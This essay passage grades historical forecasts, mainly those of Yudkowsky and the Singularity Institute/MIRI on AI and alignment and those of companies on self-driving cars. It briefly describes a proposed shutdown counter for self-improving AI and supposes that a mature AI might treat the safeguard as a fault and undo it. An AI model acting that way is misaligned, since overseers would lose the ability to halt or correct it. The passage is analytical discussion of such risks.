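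He arrived at the deadline by estimating when each technology would arrive if progress continued at the current rate and none of the others came first. He estimated 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading (copying a human mind into a computer). For nanotechnology, he gave a 65 per cent chance of arrival between 2007 and 2015, a 95 per cent chance between 2002 and 2020, and even odds by 2012. After news of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier.

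So the target year for AI was the year in which he expected nanotechnology. He estimated that AI would arrive ten years too late unless somebody sped it up, and he thought money and effort could speed up AI more easily than uploading. In a 1999 mailing list message, he also called 2020 the most realistic date for AI and gave 2006 as the most optimistic date for his own project. His preferred target, 2005, was a year earlier than that. He conceded in the plan that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was "a touch unrealistic".

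### Two programmers, two dozen staff and a thousand volunteers

The smallest budget that Yudkowsky recommended paid for two programmers. He guessed that they would need about $100,000 to start, and that the institute should have $300,000 available to be sure of lasting three years. One programmer would work on tools and Yudkowsky would work on the AI itself. He wrote that two full-time programmers could lay the foundations but were unlikely to bring about the Singularity.

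With a major donor or a successful grant application, the staff would grow to a couple of dozen, including a few researchers and some publicity staff. He thought a group of that size could probably reach the goal given unlimited time, though perhaps not by 2010. With $100 million to $1 billion or more, the institute "should definitely" succeed and might beat the deadline. He warned that these figures might not even be the right order of magnitude, because he had found very little information on what charities cost to run. His one comparison was the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity, which spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff in 1999.

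Two programmers working for three years would supply six person-years, and two dozen people working for ten years would supply 240. Cyc has taken about 2,000 person-years and still can't learn by itself. But Yudkowsky's staff numbers left out most of the labour, which he expected other people to supply for free. He wrote that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. The institute would instead write the core of the AI and release it as open-source software. Volunteers and companies would then improve it for their own reasons, as they had improved Linux.

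There is little sign of strategic misrepresentation by Yudkowsky. He did have something to gain, because he was proposing an institute that would employ him and said that without funding he would soon have to work part-time. But he told donors that the smallest budget wouldn't be enough, which someone trying to make the job look cheap would be unlikely to do.

### Flare, Aicore and Elisson

The dates were based on a sequence of 14 technical stages. Yudkowsky had worked out the stages backwards, starting with the finished mind and asking what would make it easier to build.

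The sequence began with Flare, a new programming language. Programmers usually keep the reasons for their code in their heads, or write them in comments that the computer ignores. Flare would store programs and data in a format that let people and other programs attach notes to any part. An AI could then record what each piece of a program was for and use those notes to improve the program, and would eventually do the same to its own code.

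Aicore was the shared core of the AI. Developers would add modules to it, each covering one subject, such as chess or a company's cash flow. Each module would represent the things in its subject and detect simple facts about them. With Aicore, it would relate those facts to a goal and produce designs to achieve that goal. Aicore would supply general abilities such as planning and prediction, so developers would only have to describe the subject.

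The most important subject was computer code. An AI with a good module for code would first help people find mistakes in their programs. Companies would pay for this, and their money would create an AI industry. Later versions would rewrite the AI itself. The sequence would end with Elisson, the seed AI that Yudkowsky had described in 1998 in "Coding a Transhuman AI". Its builders would explain to Elisson every part of itself, from the lowest-level code to the reasons for the overall design, so that it could redesign them all.

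He hoped to release a first version of Flare within six months to a year, and a version good enough for AI work within one to two years. He expected Aicore to do something impressive after two or three years and to be ready for business use a year later, so he did not expect a large group of users in the first four years. If the project had started an AI "gold rush" by then, he wrote, it should be possible to do the rest of the work in six years.

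These four and six years add up to the ten he had until 2010. But he had scheduled only the first versions of Flare and Aicore, and thought it pointless to schedule anything later. He gave no estimate of the work that had to fit into the six years, so they seem to be the time left before the deadline.

Yudkowsky called all his development times wild guesses that might stretch indefinitely and were less likely to shrink. He thought a plan that needed people to work at half their maximum effort was solid, while one that needed 90 per cent would leave nothing for surprises. But he could not add spare years to the schedule, because he believed nanotechnology had fixed the end date.

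He was less cautious about the history of AI. He thought researchers had tried to design a whole mind only once, in Eurisko, the program Lenat wrote before Cyc that could invent new rules of thumb. He found it "oddly comforting" that there was no long history of failure, and said of Eurisko that "it did pretty well". This is an outside view with a reference class of one, and even that case was discouraging, because Eurisko stalled and Lenat turned to Cyc instead. A class that included the other ambitious AI projects since Dartmouth would have suggested a much later date.

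### Fewer people, but brilliant ones

Some time after the institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the plan saying that much of it was obsolete. He wrote that his better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. A private research team would do the work in three stages. The institute no longer planned to use open-source methods and might not need an AI industry. If seed AI turned out to be harder than expected, the institute could fall back on the old plan.

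In about a year, Yudkowsky went from arguing that no single project could build a mind to planning to build one with a single project. He attributed the change to a better theory, set out in a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", and mentioned no working program that had tested it. Estimates usually change when people start the work and find out what it involves. Yudkowsky lowered his because he had thought of a better design, which is much weaker evidence that the job is small.

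In October 2000, when it was about three months old, the institute published a forecast on its website. Its best guess was that its own AI would pass the human level "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", though it said this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky had estimated that AI would arrive in 2020 if nobody intervened, so the institute was predicting that its work would bring AI ten to twelve years sooner.

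In a 2001 version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky gave a funding figure for the earliest date. He wrote that he had a target date and did not make projections. He would like to finish in 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance if someone gave him $100 million a year. He added that the institute itself would like to finish in 2008 or so. Four years at that rate comes to $400 million, the same order of magnitude as the money in McCarthy's joke about Einsteins and the Manhattan Project, which Yudkowsky had quoted in the plan.

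"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" presented his next theory. He described a mind as having five levels, each built from the one below: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Aicore's modules became something like the senses. On this theory, AI researchers had failed because they tried to build thoughts without the lower levels that give them meaning.

By 2005 Yudkowsky had moved on to an unpublished successor to this theory. He discussed staffing in "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", a web page for people who hoped to join the project, which the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). Yudkowsky wrote that a project could trade off the depth of its theory, the time it took, the number of people and how clever they were. He said his new theory was deep enough to save time and might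 let the institute manage with fewer people, but "those few people will have to be brilliant". He knew people who had understood "Levels of Organization" on the first reading and could fill in its gaps from a few hints, but who he thought still lacked the ability to work on an AI project.

This is hard to grade as an estimate of effort because it doesn't include a number. Yudkowsky had reduced the routine work in his plan by requiring more insight, which person-years don't measure. Five people working for five years is only 25 person-years, but if almost nobody in the world is good enough, the hard part is finding the five. It is also difficult to refute, since anyone could explain a failure by saying that the staff weren't brilliant enough.

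### What became of the designs

The institute began developing Flare in 2001 and dropped it within a few years. Its 2001 documentation, which Garfinkel quotes, said that "Flare is really good" and would solve problems that people could not realistically solve in any other language. Few programmers ever used it. In the plan, Yudkowsky intended to write early versions of Aicore in Python until Flare was ready. He considered anything short of the full Flare a hack for AI work. Python later became the main language of AI research.

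Nobody built Aicore or Elisson. The institute had given up Aicore's role in creating an industry when it switched to a private team, and it never returned to the fallback plan. Yudkowsky's prediction that helping programmers would be a natural and profitable early use for AI did hold up. AI systems that write and check code are now a large business, but they learned to program from examples, without a hand-written module for code.

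The theory papers are harder to judge. Garfinkel suspects that "Coding a Transhuman AI" has not held up well, because he knows of no promising later work that builds on it, but he says he only skimmed it and hadn't properly read "Levels of Organization" either. Later progress in AI is better evidence. Yudkowsky thought that a seed AI needed a tremendous amount of original and brilliant programming, and that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would not be enough. The institute likewise denied, on its web page of October 2000, that general intelligence would appear if people "simply add enough data or computing power". Today's most capable systems depend heavily on both. Perhaps an AI that redesigns itself will still need a theory like his, but AI's general abilities have advanced much further without one than he expected.

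### How much extra work Friendliness would add

The original plan contained little about how to give an AI good goals. Yudkowsky worried more that nervous board members would demand, at the last minute, something like Asimov's laws, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. He thought such rules wouldn't work and wanted the engineers to decide.

By June 2001 he had written *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length treatment of the problem (Yudkowsky, 2001). It carries an endorsement from Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Yudkowsky expected that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. A careless rival would therefore gain little by leaving Friendliness out, and differences in funding or talent would matter more to who finished first.

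The estimate was low because the programmers wouldn't have to write down what the AI should do in every situation. The AI would treat their description of its goals as evidence about what they meant, so it could ask for corrections and accept them. It would already have the intelligence to understand them, because the programmers had to build that intelligence anyway.

One of Yudkowsky's safeguards shows how manageable the remaining work looked. Because an AI that rewrites itself might change faster than its programmers could check, he proposed a counter for the improvements it made while nobody was watching. At 50,000 the AI would stop improving itself and call the programmers. At 51,000 it would save its state and shut down, and at 51,050 an emergency program would shut it down whether or not it cooperated. He considered the basic version a fairly ordinary programming problem. But he recognized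 that a mature AI might notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and see this as a fault to fix, so past a certain point the safeguard would work only if the AI agreed with the reason for it.

The ten per cent figure covers only programmer-hours, not all the work needed to solve the problem. Yudkowsky wrote that Friendliness might take great depth of understanding, even compared with what is needed to create AI. Reaching that understanding could take much longer than writing the code, and he did not estimate how long.

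He also said the figure depended on computing power. If programmers had barely enough, they would have to understand intelligence very well to build an AI, and he thought this would take more genius than making it Friendly. If they had far more than they needed, they could use what he called directed evolution, in which a computer tries many variations of a program and keeps the best. They could then succeed without understanding the result. He thought Friendliness would be harder in that case and could take up most of their effort.

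Engineers have since built general systems by training large neural networks, which is closer to the second case because nobody fully understands the result. Training differs from evolution, but it is even less like writing a seed AI by hand. By his own theory, the ten per cent figure therefore probably doesn't apply to these systems, and he deserves credit for saying in advance when it would fail. Nobody can calculate an overrun ratio for the figure, because nobody has finished either of the jobs it compares.

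The low estimate affected his advice. He concluded that delay would not make Friendliness easier, and that the best time to build a Friendly AI was shortly after computers became powerful enough. His case for hurrying would have been much weaker if he had expected Friendliness to take ten times as much work as the rest of the AI.

### Grading the targets and the forecasts

| Statement | Kind | Result by October 2026 | Overrun ratio |
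|---|---|---|---|
| A seed AI by 2010, preferably 2005 (the plan) | Target | Missed | Not a forecast |
| Nanotechnology by about 2010 (the plan) | Forecast | Has not arrived | At least 2.6 |
| AI by about 2020 if nobody intervenes (the plan) | Conditional forecast | No AI has redesigned itself far past the human level | At least 1.3 |
| The institute's own AI by about 2008 or 2010 (October 2000) | Forecast that depends on funding | The institute built no such AI | At least 2.6 to 3.3 |
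| A reasonable chance of 2005 with $100 million a year (2001) | Conditional estimate | The money never came | None |

Missing the 2010 target is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement, because he had said it wasn't the most likely date. But his reason for the target was wrong. Nobody has built the machines he feared, and his 95 per cent range ended in 2020. He wrote that, with nanotechnology so close, people could not be picky about what kind of Singularity they got. If anyone had been able to act on that advice, the false deadline would have given them a reason to run a dangerous machine too early.

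His forecast of 2020 looks much better. Measured by the ratio of predicted to actual time, it has so far been more accurate than Simon and Newell's forecast for chess and Minsky's for AI as a whole. He based it on the general pace of progress in the world, whereas his much worse forecast for the institute's AI depended on his own project. Like Goertzel, he was better at guessing roughly when general AI might come than who would build it and how.

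The institute said that its forecast of 2008 or 2010 depended on funding, as ERDA's planners did for fusion, but it didn't say how much money it would need to meet each date. That makes it hard to say how far a lack of money excuses the forecast. The estimate of $100 million a year is clearer, but nobody ever tested it, because the institute never had anything like that sum. Companies have since spent many billions of dollars on general AI over a much longer period, so $100 million a year would have been enough only if Yudkowsky's design was far more efficient than theirs, and nothing the institute built suggests that it was.

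### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

By 2022 Yudkowsky had become one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, and was saying that it would almost certainly kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other smart people who had thought about the question for a long time. He offered six examples in support. The two he considered fairly clear-cut were Yudkowsky's predictions that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction by default, and that the institute's small team had a substantial chance of building general AI by about 2010.

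Garfinkel considered three other examples more open to dispute. In one, from a 2008 debate, Yudkowsky described a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power producing an AI that could reprogram itself. In Garfinkel's view, the growth of computing power and data since then counts against this, though it has not settled the matter. The sixth example was that, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

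Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would surely give a more positive impression. His list is therefore evidence that Yudkowsky made some bad forecasts, but not of how often he made them. Garfinkel defended the selection by saying that people already held Yudkowsky in very high regard and that Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. He also thought there was about an even chance that he would later want to correct something in the essay.

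Several readers objected that the clearest examples were too old. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he wrote them, and one reader compared the criticism to digging up somebody's school essays. Yudkowsky has also disowned them, telling readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named Eliezer Yudkowsky". Garfinkel had anticipated the point about age, arguing that twenty isn't all that young and that the early belief closely resembled the later one, since both predicted that a new technology would soon destroy humanity.

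The disavowal is relevant to how far to trust Yudkowsky now, because someone who has learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it, but it doesn't change how the old estimates turned out. It also covers only the period up to 2001, which includes the plan, the website's forecast and *Creating Friendly AI*. The web page for seed AI programmers came later, when he was in his twenties and still expected a very small team to be enough. Garfinkel complained that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he mostly discussed his failure to see how hard and how important alignment was, and gave much less attention to his error about how soon a small team could build AI.

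Another objection was that the institute's fifteen-year range, which it called only a guess, was hardly a confident prediction. One reader thought it sounded more like a 70 per cent range than a 90 per cent one. If so, and if the remaining 30 per cent was split evenly between earlier and later dates, the institute gave AI about a 15 per cent chance of coming after 2020. Events that unlikely happen quite often, so this miss alone would be weak evidence of overconfidence.

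But there is some evidence that Yudkowsky meant the range to be more cautious than that. In an undated remark that readers have quoted, he said that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it to 2005 to 2020 so that an earlier or later date "didn't seem very likely". The nanotechnology forecast is also harder to explain as bad luck, because he had stated a 95 per cent range. If he split the remaining 5 per cent evenly between earlier and later dates, he left only a 2.5 per cent chance of a date after 2020.

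Yudkowsky had discussed these forecasts briefly before Garfinkel's essay appeared, in a piece written partly as an imaginary conversation. He agreed that his younger self had been plainly wrong, but thought it unfair to hold him to modern standards, because in 1999 almost nobody put probabilities on such dates. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because Yudkowsky had already written in the plan that people should express beliefs as "curves and probabilities", and had put probabilities on the arrival of nanotechnology, though over too narrow a range of dates.

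One commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepted most of the facts but disputed what followed from them. He called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, since most people with no failed predictions never made any big claims. He thought Yudkowsky was probably overconfident but unusually good at identifying which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel answered that being an innovative thinker and giving reliable probabilities are different skills, and that he was questioning only the second.

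In 2001 very few people were asking how to give a powerful AI good goals, and Yudkowsky saw that answering this might take more understanding than building the AI. His estimates of how many people and years the work would need were much less reliable, and a donor deciding whether to fund the institute would have needed those estimates.

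## How the same institute revised its estimates, 2006 to 2026

In 2000 the Singularity Institute guessed that its AI would surpass human intelligence in about 2008 or 2010. In 2008 the institute was not building an AI, and Yudkowsky was publishing essays about his early mistakes. Over the next two decades its leaders kept raising their estimate of the remaining work, until they concluded that researchers would almost certainly not finish in time.

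### Yudkowsky's account of his mistake

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates his change of mind to late 2002. He looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and concluded that, if anyone had managed to carry them out, they would have killed him and everyone else. He realised that he had to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet." He found this hard, partly because people in the field gave credit to anyone who had code, or at least claimed to be ready to write it once they had funding.

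In the essay he also rejects the reasoning behind his first target date. In 1999 he had aimed for 2010 because he expected dangerous nanotechnology by then, though that deadline was no evidence of how long the work would take. He had also argued that the danger justified going ahead without full understanding. By 2008 he thought that a project could be better than all its rivals and still kill everyone, because the difficulty of the problem doesn't depend on the competition.

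He wrote this six years after the event. On his web page for would-be programmers, from about 2005, he still expected a few brilliant people to be enough, so he seems to have stopped claiming to be ready well before he gave up on the idea of a small team.

Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and Voss, commented under the essay that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first was unlikely to win. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a separate module and that the two problems were one, with many of the possible solutions ruled out as unsafe. His reply undermines his 2001 estimate that Friendliness would add at most a tenth to the programming, because that estimate treated Friendliness as a separable part of the job.

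### Years of training before the research

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) added a training stage to the work. He argued that people able to make progress on Friendly AI would have to train full-time for years before anyone urgently needed them. He gave the example of Mozart, who began composing as a small child but took another 13 years to write outstanding symphonies.

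He also thought money could do little to shorten this. If a foundation offered $100 million for Friendly AI research, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to sound relevant without becoming interested in the problem. Five years earlier he had thought that $100 million a year would give him a reasonable chance of finishing by 2005. He had since changed his mind about what was scarce, and therefore about how much preparation the job included, although no research line had failed and no new machine had appeared. He still gave no figure for the research itself.

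### Half a million dollars a year

The clearest budget from this period comes from February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute and published his notes. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised somewhat more than that, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Its staff said they were still laying the basic groundwork, and that once they had that and the right team, a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year. They did not say for how many years, so the estimate has no total.

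Part of the groundwork was to find out how a system could keep rewriting its own code while keeping the same overall goal. An AI that slightly altered its goal in one rewrite would pass the change on to every later version. When Karnofsky said he saw few impressive achievements, the institute answered that it had often changed direction. For example, it had dropped the programming language Flare because Yudkowsky decided it was the wrong problem.

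Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed the institute again that May. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, said it seemed to have enough money for its current work, and that there was an "unknown gap" before anyone might need the results. Karnofsky compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, suspected the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI might not apply to what actually happened. If he was right, the institute faced the same problem as the cancer campaigners of 1970, who could not estimate the work because they did not yet know what it was.

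The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) is far more cautious than the forecast of 2000 and gives no date for a Friendly AI. Its first step towards solving the open problems of Friendly AI is to clarify what those problems are. Another $500,000 a year would have paid for two more full-time researchers, along with prizes, workshops and a summer programme for gifted students. Yudkowsky was to return to the research after finishing his books on rationality.

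In mid-2012, the institute's *Building toward a Friendly AI team* called for "superhero mathematicians" who could win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and who were also altruistic, unusually rational and committed to reducing the risk from AI. The institute acknowledged that the number of such people on Earth "may be very close to 0", so it planned to find people with the mathematical ability, train them in the other qualities, and try out the most promising for three months.

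A commenter pointed out that recruits fresh from school contests would need five to ten more years to learn enough for basic research. By that estimate, teenagers found in 2012 would have started between 2017 and 2022. The reply was that the institute could use those years to interest the recruits in rationality and the risks of AI. The plan had moved from the few "brilliant" people Yudkowsky described in 2005 to researchers who mostly still had to be trained, which lengthened the schedule without adding to the budget.

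### Fifty years to repair a badly built AI

Around the start of 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and cut back its public outreach to concentrate on mathematics. Its original mission was to create a Friendly AI, but its stated aim was now to ensure that smarter-than-human AI had good effects, and to build one itself only if necessary.

Yudkowsky still described the task much as before. In an October 2013 strategy discussion (transcript in MIRI 2014), he said that civilisation wasn't handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He said the work did not have to happen at MIRI, but whoever did it would have to design for safety from the start. He had little hope of approaching an AGI project "30 years from now" and giving its builders results that would make their machine safe.

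He then gave a rare figure for an extreme case of the alternative, in which engineers produce an AI by randomly varying its rules of behaviour and keeping whatever works best in simulation, and those rules also control how the AI changes itself. He said that "maybe with an additional 50 years of research" people could learn to get something useful out of it. The remark was offhand, and he was much less worried about the machine learning of the day, at least at its existing level of power. But Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, said in the same discussion that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably a massive jumble of machine learning and other narrow methods. So MIRI's leaders already thought that the most likely kind of AGI would be very hard to make safe afterwards.

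Around 2017 Yudkowsky argued on Arbital, an explanatory website, that a responsible team would take at least 50 per cent longer to build a safe advanced AI, or two years longer if that was less, than a reckless team with the same ideas and computers would take to build an unsafe one. In 2001 he had said that safety would take a tenth of the programmer-hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one measures labour and the later one is a minimum for calendar time. Even so, he no longer thought a careless rival would gain only a little by leaving safety out.

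He had also stopped predicting a year for AGI. In a March 2016 comment on Econlib, an economics website, he wrote that he did not know when it would arrive and that "nobody else has good knowledge either".

### The money came and the research failed

MIRI then got funding on the scale it had mentioned in 2011. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky helped to lead, gave it $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Cryptocurrency holders also gave large sums. The "several million dollars a year" had been conditional on having the groundwork and the team, which never came. Unlike ERDA's fusion planners, who had a list of machines but too little money to build them, MIRI was funded but could not yet say what to build.

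MIRI's main effort from 2017 was to find an alternative to neural networks, a way of building capable AI systems that people could understand from the start. It hired programmers to test ideas in code, and from 2018 it kept most of the results secret in case they helped others build dangerous AI sooner.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced that this programme had largely failed. He said neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether to blame the theory, their execution or the difficulty of the subject. They gave it up partly because they were moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. In 2017 MIRI had already raised its probability that AGI would arrive before 2035.

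### Dying with dignity

A year later, in the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (November 2021), Yudkowsky was asked how he would reassign researchers if he could direct them all. He first answered, "I don't know." He thought the situation looked "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone". His best suggestion was to prepare for an unexpected stroke of luck, which he described as trying to die with more dignity. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects such remarks from MIRI's conversations that autumn.

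On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should work to improve its odds of survival, however low they were. He proposed measuring dignity in bits, with one bit for each doubling of the odds. A project that raised the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million would earn one bit, even though both chances round to zero. Readers could take the post as an April Fools' joke, but he had been saying much the same for months. This scale can rank projects, but it doesn't estimate the total work needed.

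That June, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", he came closer to estimating the total effort. He thought that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On this view, almost all the remaining work is what Armstrong and colleagues call insight, and only six months of it is grind. In 1999 he had allowed ten years for the whole job, most of it for programming.

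In January 2024 MIRI, a charity founded to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible, announced that its first priority was now to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its second was to explain the danger to the public. Research came third, because MIRI doubted that it would succeed in time unless policy changes allowed more time for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website allows a hundred years for alignment, but only with unlimited retries. If the work did take until 2125, the institute's forecast of 2008 or 2010 would have an overrun ratio between 12 and 16. This ratio is based on the institute's own later opinion of the difficulty, so it measures how far its leaders changed their minds. The true ratio could turn out much lower.

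### Did the institute learn or overcorrect?

The best argument that the institute learned is that it had good reasons for most of its revisions. Yudkowsky raised his estimate when he saw what his designs would have done, and the institute's leaders gave up their main programme when it stalled. Announcing that failure was unlikely to help a charity that depends on donations. Yudkowsky had also warned in 2001 that Friendliness would be harder if AI came from trial and error with abundant computing power, which is roughly what happened. His revision twenty years later applied that condition, so it was not just a change of mood.

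Much of the pessimism also comes from the deadline. If alignment needs thirty years of research, a group that expects dangerous AI in thirty years has a fair chance of finishing in time. If the group later comes to expect dangerous AI in ten years, it should lose most of its hope, even if its estimate of the work hasn't changed.

The opposing argument is that Yudkowsky reversed his conclusion but remained just as confident. Garfinkel claims in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. He reasoned from his own theory of intelligence both in 2000, when he concluded that a small team might soon succeed, and by 2022, when he concluded that practically everyone would fail. He didn't start from how long other hard problems had taken in either case. Yudkowsky himself often warns that "reversed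 stupidity is not intelligence", meaning that the opposite of a bad idea can be just as bad.

MIRI's failure is also weaker evidence than it may seem. A small group looked for a replacement for neural networks for about three years and didn't find one. This is some evidence of how hard they are to replace, but little evidence about whether the thousands of people who now work with neural networks can make them safe. MIRI's leaders argue that those people will fail too, but their argument isn't based on having tried to make neural networks safe themselves.

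The institute's estimates of the work rose almost every time it revised them. Someone who uses her evidence fully can't predict which way she will next revise her estimate, because if she could, she would revise it now. The pattern suggests that the institute's earlier revisions were too small, and it counts slightly against the idea that the latest one went too far.

The institute seems to have been learning, though rather slowly, as it revised its estimates up to 2013. Its move to a much longer and less certain estimate after 2020 is also reasonable. Its near-certainty of failure is harder to justify, because it depends less on the amount of work required than on the claim that humanity gets only one try.

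That claim was already in dispute in 2013. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, asked Yudkowsky in the MIRI discussion whether he distrusted every statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky said he would trust a thousand successful trials to predict the next one if all of them came from the same distribution. But he thought earlier successes would prove little about an AI that had become far more intelligent, because its builders would never have tested it in that situation. Steinhardt doubted that a system that had worked well ten thousand times would suddenly do something terrible. If lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, researchers get many of the retries that the hundred-year estimate allows for and can start using them now.

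## Self-driving cars and the cost of rare failures

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagreed about whether the builders of very capable AI will be able to learn from its failures. Companies that build self-driving cars can certainly learn from theirs. A person behind the wheel can take over, and the company can study each mistake and try again the next day. Most of these companies also had plenty of money, but they missed nearly every date they announced.

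### The DARPA races

In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. None of the 15 starters finished, and the best got stuck after a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005. Five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours.

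The third contest, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air base in California. The cars had to obey traffic rules, park, and deal with one another and with cars driven by people. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course of about 60 miles.

In under four years, the best teams had gone from driving seven miles in the desert to driving 60 miles in traffic. For the 60-mile drive, DARPA had closed the streets to the public, and the course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Still, after such fast progress, it was natural to expect robot taxis soon. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its own project in 2009, which became the company Waymo in 2016.

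### What the companies promised

In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said "you can count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could experience self-driving cars. Carmakers and taxi firms soon set their own dates. In the table, a promise for a given year is due at the end of that year, and the lower bounds are calculated as of October 2026.

| Promise | Outcome | Overrun ratio |
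|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012: ordinary people can ride within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 | 1.6 |
| Nissan, 2013: several self-driving models on sale by 2020 | None on sale | At least 1.8 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla owners must still supervise their cars | At least 5.4 |
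| Ford, 2016: a taxi fleet without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford gave up on its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 | At least 1.9 |
| Lyft, 2016: most of its rides in self-driving cars within five years | A tiny share | At least 2 |
| General Motors, 2017: a robot taxi service in a big city in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 and stopped in October 2023 | 2.2 |
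| Waymo, March 2018: a driverless service open to the public that year | October 2020 | About 3 |
| Musk, April 2019: over a million Tesla robot taxis in 2020 | Far fewer, even in late 2026 | At least 4.4 |

Google's ratio of 1.6 is the lowest, but that figure is based on counting a service in a few suburbs as success. Including the company that got furthest also makes the industry's record in the table look better. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Lyft sold its unit in 2021, and Apple cancelled its car in 2024. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Cruise had been aiming for $1 billion of revenue in 2025.

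Waymo did open a service in December 2018, but with a person behind the wheel. It met the deadline by delivering less, like the software team that cut testing to keep its launch date. In a 2015 talk, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure his eldest son, then 11, never needed a driving licence. This was a target rather than a forecast, and it gave the team about four and a half years.

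Musk has made the most predictions. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2018 he expected full self-driving the next year. He said his million robot taxis would arrive "next year for sure". He then predicted some form of full or better-than-human self-driving by the end of 2020, then 2021, then 2022, then 2023. In July 2025 he expected to offer driverless rides to about half the US population by the end of that year, and in January 2026 he expected fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the country by year's end. Some smaller promises came true. For example, in June 2025 Tesla started its taxi service in Austin, Texas, on the day he had named, though with an employee in the passenger seat.

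Musk had reasons to give early dates, because Tesla had been selling a package called Full Self-Driving since 2016, years before the cars could do what the name suggests. In 2024 a judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla investors, accepting the company's argument that his statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. If so, nobody should have read them as forecasts. But he often said he was confident, and in 2023 he admitted he had been wrong before and might be again. It is hard to tell how much of his optimism was sincere and how much was strategic misrepresentation.

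### The long tail

Most driving is routine, but whether a system is reliable enough to use depends on how it handles the long tail of rare situations. Urmson gave the example of a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road. An engineer would be unlikely to anticipate this, and a car might never encounter it again, but there are a great many other situations just as unlikely.

A more serious failure ended Cruise's service. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over. The car stopped and then tried to pull over, which is usually the right thing to do after a crash, but the woman was trapped underneath. California suspended Cruise's permit, and regulators accused the company of withholding information about what the car had done.

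Suppose a car fails in 1,000 kinds of situation, and each kind comes up once in 10 million miles. The car then fails about once every 10,000 miles. If its engineers drive it a million miles, they will meet only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. After they fix all 95, the car will still fail about once every 11,000 miles, which is only slightly safer than before.

Measuring how safe the car has become is also hard. If it fails at a rate of F per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ⁿᶠ when F is small. It falls to 5 per cent when nF is about 3. So if a car has driven n miles without a failure, its makers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

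By this rule, a perfect run over the 60-mile course in 2007 showed only that a car probably failed less than once in 20 miles. In August 2012, Google reported that its cars had driven more than 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident, which meant they probably had less than one accident per 100,000 miles. American drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles, and Google's test drivers were ready to take over, so Brin could not yet have known that his cars were safer than people.

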